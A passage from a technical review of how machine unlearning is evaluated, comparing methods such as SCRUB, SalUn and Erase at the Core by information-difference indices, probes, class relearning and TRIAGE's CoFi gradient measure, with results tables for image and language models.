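with both sums over the layers. Suppose that a network has three layers, with estimates of 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30 for the original model, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.15 for the retrained one, and 0.32, 0.29 and 0.24 for the unlearned one. The numerator is 0.12 and the denominator is 0.20, so IDI is 0.6. A value of 0 means that the total matches the retrained model's, and 1 means that it matches the original's. A negative value means that the activations reveal less than the retrained model's do.

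The model with a new last layer has an IDI of exactly 1, because its earlier layers are unchanged from the original model. On CIFAR-10, SalUn (0.94) and random relabelling (0.83) were not much better, while SCRUB (−0.06) was close to the retrained model. When CF-5, which fine-tunes only the last few layers, unlearned five ImageNet classes, it nearly matched the retrained model under a membership attack, but its IDI was 0.70. A method's score can change a lot with the dataset. On ImageNet, SCRUB's IDI rose to 0.52 and SalUn's fell to 0.34.

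The word "information" can mislead, because IDI in practice measures how easily newly trained layers can pick out the forgotten class. An aeroplane remains recognisable even in a network retrained without aeroplanes, since its early layers still pass on most of the picture. Subtracting the retrained model's estimate is therefore essential, but the ratio becomes unstable if the original and retrained models have nearly equal totals.

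### What a retrained model's activations reveal

A simpler test uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's frozen activations. A probe can recognise the forgotten class even if unlearning succeeded. For example, a network trained without any images of cars may have learned features for wheels and windows from lorries, and a probe can combine those features to detect cars.

Seo and colleagues measured this effect. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe recognised the forgotten class 92.9% of the time in the original model and still 65.4% of the time in the retrained one. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 47.6% and 24.0%. Without a retrained model for comparison, a probe result of 65% on CIFAR-10 would therefore look like a serious leak.

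Seo and colleagues also measured the share of variation in the forgotten images' activations that lies along the main directions of the retained images' activations. It was 0.34 in the original model and 0.79 in the retrained one. Training on a class apparently gives it directions of its own, and without that training, a network represents the class's images using features of other classes. A method can also remove too much information. On Tiny-ImageNet, retraining the last few layers from scratch lowered the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class to 12.8%, about half the retrained model's figure, but accuracy on the retained classes fell from 58.0% to 19.1%.

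Jeon and colleagues ran a similar test by giving each model a new last layer and training it on 2% of the original data. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class reached at most 41% for the retrained model, but more than 82% for Bad Teacher, SalUn and random relabelling. The gap shows that these models kept information that training on the other classes does not provide.

A probe trained on labelled examples might still learn much of the forgotten class from those examples. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, avoid this by using no images. They draw random vectors in the space of the last hidden layer's activations and use the unlearned model's classifier to assign each to a class. They keep the vectors that it assigns most confidently to retained classes, relabel those it assigns least confidently as the forgotten class, and train only the last layer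 on these two groups. One training step on the relabelled vectors helps recover the forgotten class if their average points in roughly the same direction as the average activation of real images from that class.

The table shows average accuracy on forgotten classes before and after this procedure, for ResNet-18 networks that had each unlearned one class.

| Model | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | Tiny-ImageNet, before | Tiny-ImageNet, after |
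|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 32.7% | 0.0% | 39.4% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% | 3.4% | 44.2% |
| DELETE (a distillation method) | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.2% | 33.8% |
| SalUn | 8.4% | 80.9% | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.2% | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 37.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the results for Bad Teacher, DELETE and SalUn are strong evidence of incomplete unlearning, while SCRUB and fine-tuning are level with the retrained model. On Tiny-ImageNet, eight of the ten methods that Dehghani and colleagues tested ended below the retrained model. SCRUB's rise from 0% to 36% would have looked like a failure without the retrained model for comparison.

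Dehghani and colleagues emphasize the worst case more. For each of ten classes, they compute a score that combines recovery of the forgotten class with preserved accuracy on the others, then subtract the retrained model's score. They report the largest of the ten differences. On CIFAR-10, this largest difference was positive for all ten methods, including fine-tuning, whose average recovery was slightly below the retrained model's. The worst case matters to people whose data are in that class, but the largest of ten noisy differences will usually be positive even if the average difference is zero.

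The retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class ranges from about 33% to 65% across these three studies, all of which used ResNet-18. The studies trained their probes on different data, and their networks and forgotten classes also differed. No single accuracy threshold can therefore show that a model has forgotten, and each probe needs its own retrained control.

#### Readable information and used information

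A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. For example, the activations of the model with a new last layer still separate the forgotten class, but its classifier doesn't use the difference. Testing whether a model relies on some information would require removing it from the activations and checking whether the predictions change, which a probe doesn't do.

Anyone with the weights can train a new last layer to recover information about a forgotten class, even if the model itself doesn't use that information. But a probe's result concerns only the class as a whole. Dehghani and colleagues stress that recovering a class doesn't establish that the model memorised particular training images, which is what matters for a request to delete one person's photographs.

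### Single examples

Measures such as CKA are poorly suited to small forget sets, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because removing a few images hardly changes a network's activations on thousands of others. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues instead use membership inference on the activations. In one experiment, they unlearned ten images from one CIFAR-10 class, then tried to distinguish them from test images using each image's nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer. They ran the same attack on a retrained model and reported the difference in the attack's accuracy between the two models.

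They found that a model's outputs can suggest it has forgotten images while its activations still reveal which ones it unlearned. Their own method, *SURE*, left the smallest differences. It trains a small network to tell forgotten images from unseen ones by their activations, and changes the main network until the two are hard to tell apart. The attack covered only the last hidden layer, so earlier layers might still reveal more.

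Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also measured the L2 distance between the unlearned and retrained models' weights in the last hidden layer, after matching the units. Methods with smaller distances tended to be closer to the retrained model on an average of five other measures, including one of the attacks on activations. This result is more favorable to weight distance than most of the evidence, but it comes from about a dozen methods on a single task.

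### Unlearning in several layers

If unlearning is confined to the last layer, an obvious remedy is to unlearn in earlier layers too. In *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) attach small extra networks to the first three of a ResNet-50's four stages. At all four stages, they make the activations of forgotten images more like those of retained images, while training the network to classify the retained images as usual. The table shows some of their results for 100 random ImageNet classes. CKA measures similarity to the *original* model on new images of the forgotten classes, and IDI is shown as an absolute value.

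| Model | Accuracy, retained classes | CKA with original | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 77.6% | 86.2 | 0 |
| COLA | 73.8% | 89.3 | 0.867 |
| DUCK | 72.3% | 90.2 | 0.538 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 75.5% | 69.5 | 0.403 |
| SCRUB | 65.7% | 52.6 | 0.702 |
| Random relabelling | 9.0% | 3.4 | 0.508 |
| Erase at the Core | 73.8% | 38.7 | 0.051 |

Erase at the Core had by far the best IDI, but its CKA with the original model was low. The retrained model has a CKA of 86.2, so compared with retraining, Erase at the Core changed the activations far too much. Lee and colleagues count the low CKA as a success because they treat lower similarity to the original as stronger forgetting.

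CKA and IDI can disagree badly. COLA had the worst IDI of the ten methods tested, even though its CKA was the closest to the retrained model's. Random relabelling left the activations with almost no similarity to the original model's, but its IDI was further from zero than contrastive unlearning's. Jeon and colleagues, who developed COLA, found an IDI of only 0.04 for it in their test with five forgotten ImageNet classes. A good score on a small forget set may therefore be a poor guide to the score on a larger one.

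### TRIAGE and language models

*TRIAGE*, which Ataee and Triantafillou published in September 2026, looks inside language models, but its main score measures gradients rather than activations. The score is called *CoFi*, short for Concept Fisher. For weight i and a collection of texts C, let

F_i(C) = average over the texts in C of (∂L/∂w_i)²

where L is the model's loss on a text. The CoFi shift is the relative change in the whole list of these values:

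CoFi shift = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖ × 100%

In a linear layer, a weight's gradient is the activation coming into it multiplied by an error signal from later layers, so CoFi depends partly on activations. CoFi does not measure whether the model knows the text. On the four-weight network's training example, the active unit's gradients are 3 and 2 in the original and 0.3 and 20 in the copy rescaled by 10. The CoFi shift between the two networks is about 4,000%, although they compute the same function.

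Ataee and Triantafillou compute the CoFi shift on three kinds of text: the material to be forgotten (the target), related material that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. For Llama-3.1-8B and the WMDP topics, RMU's shifts were 7.1%, 6.0% and 0.2%, respectively. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer other answers, had a larger shift on the related material (17.8%) than on the target (7.6%), and a shift of 0.2% on Wikipedia. However, the model's accuracy on related questions fell by only 6.6%. Across 12 methods, the gap in CoFi shift between target and related material was almost uncorrelated with the same gap in accuracy (r = −0.13). CoFi may be measuring harmless changes, or the questions may not detect real damage.

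The rank correlation of 0.65 between the CoFi shift on forget text and recovery after relearning (p = 0.030) was computed from only 11 models. Without the three models that unlearning had ruined, the correlation is 0.68 but no longer significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.062). It may mostly reflect the difference between the three models that had barely changed and the other five. Among those five, Adaptive-RMU recovered the most (30.2 points) but had only the fourth-largest shift.

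The main comparison includes no retrained model, so it can't show how large a CoFi shift should be. On TOFU, most methods produced near-zero shifts in the Llama models. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that a near-zero shift could be correct, since removing a few recently added facts may need little change, or it could mean that the method did nothing. Measuring the shift between the original TOFU model and the retain-only reference would help distinguish these two possibilities.
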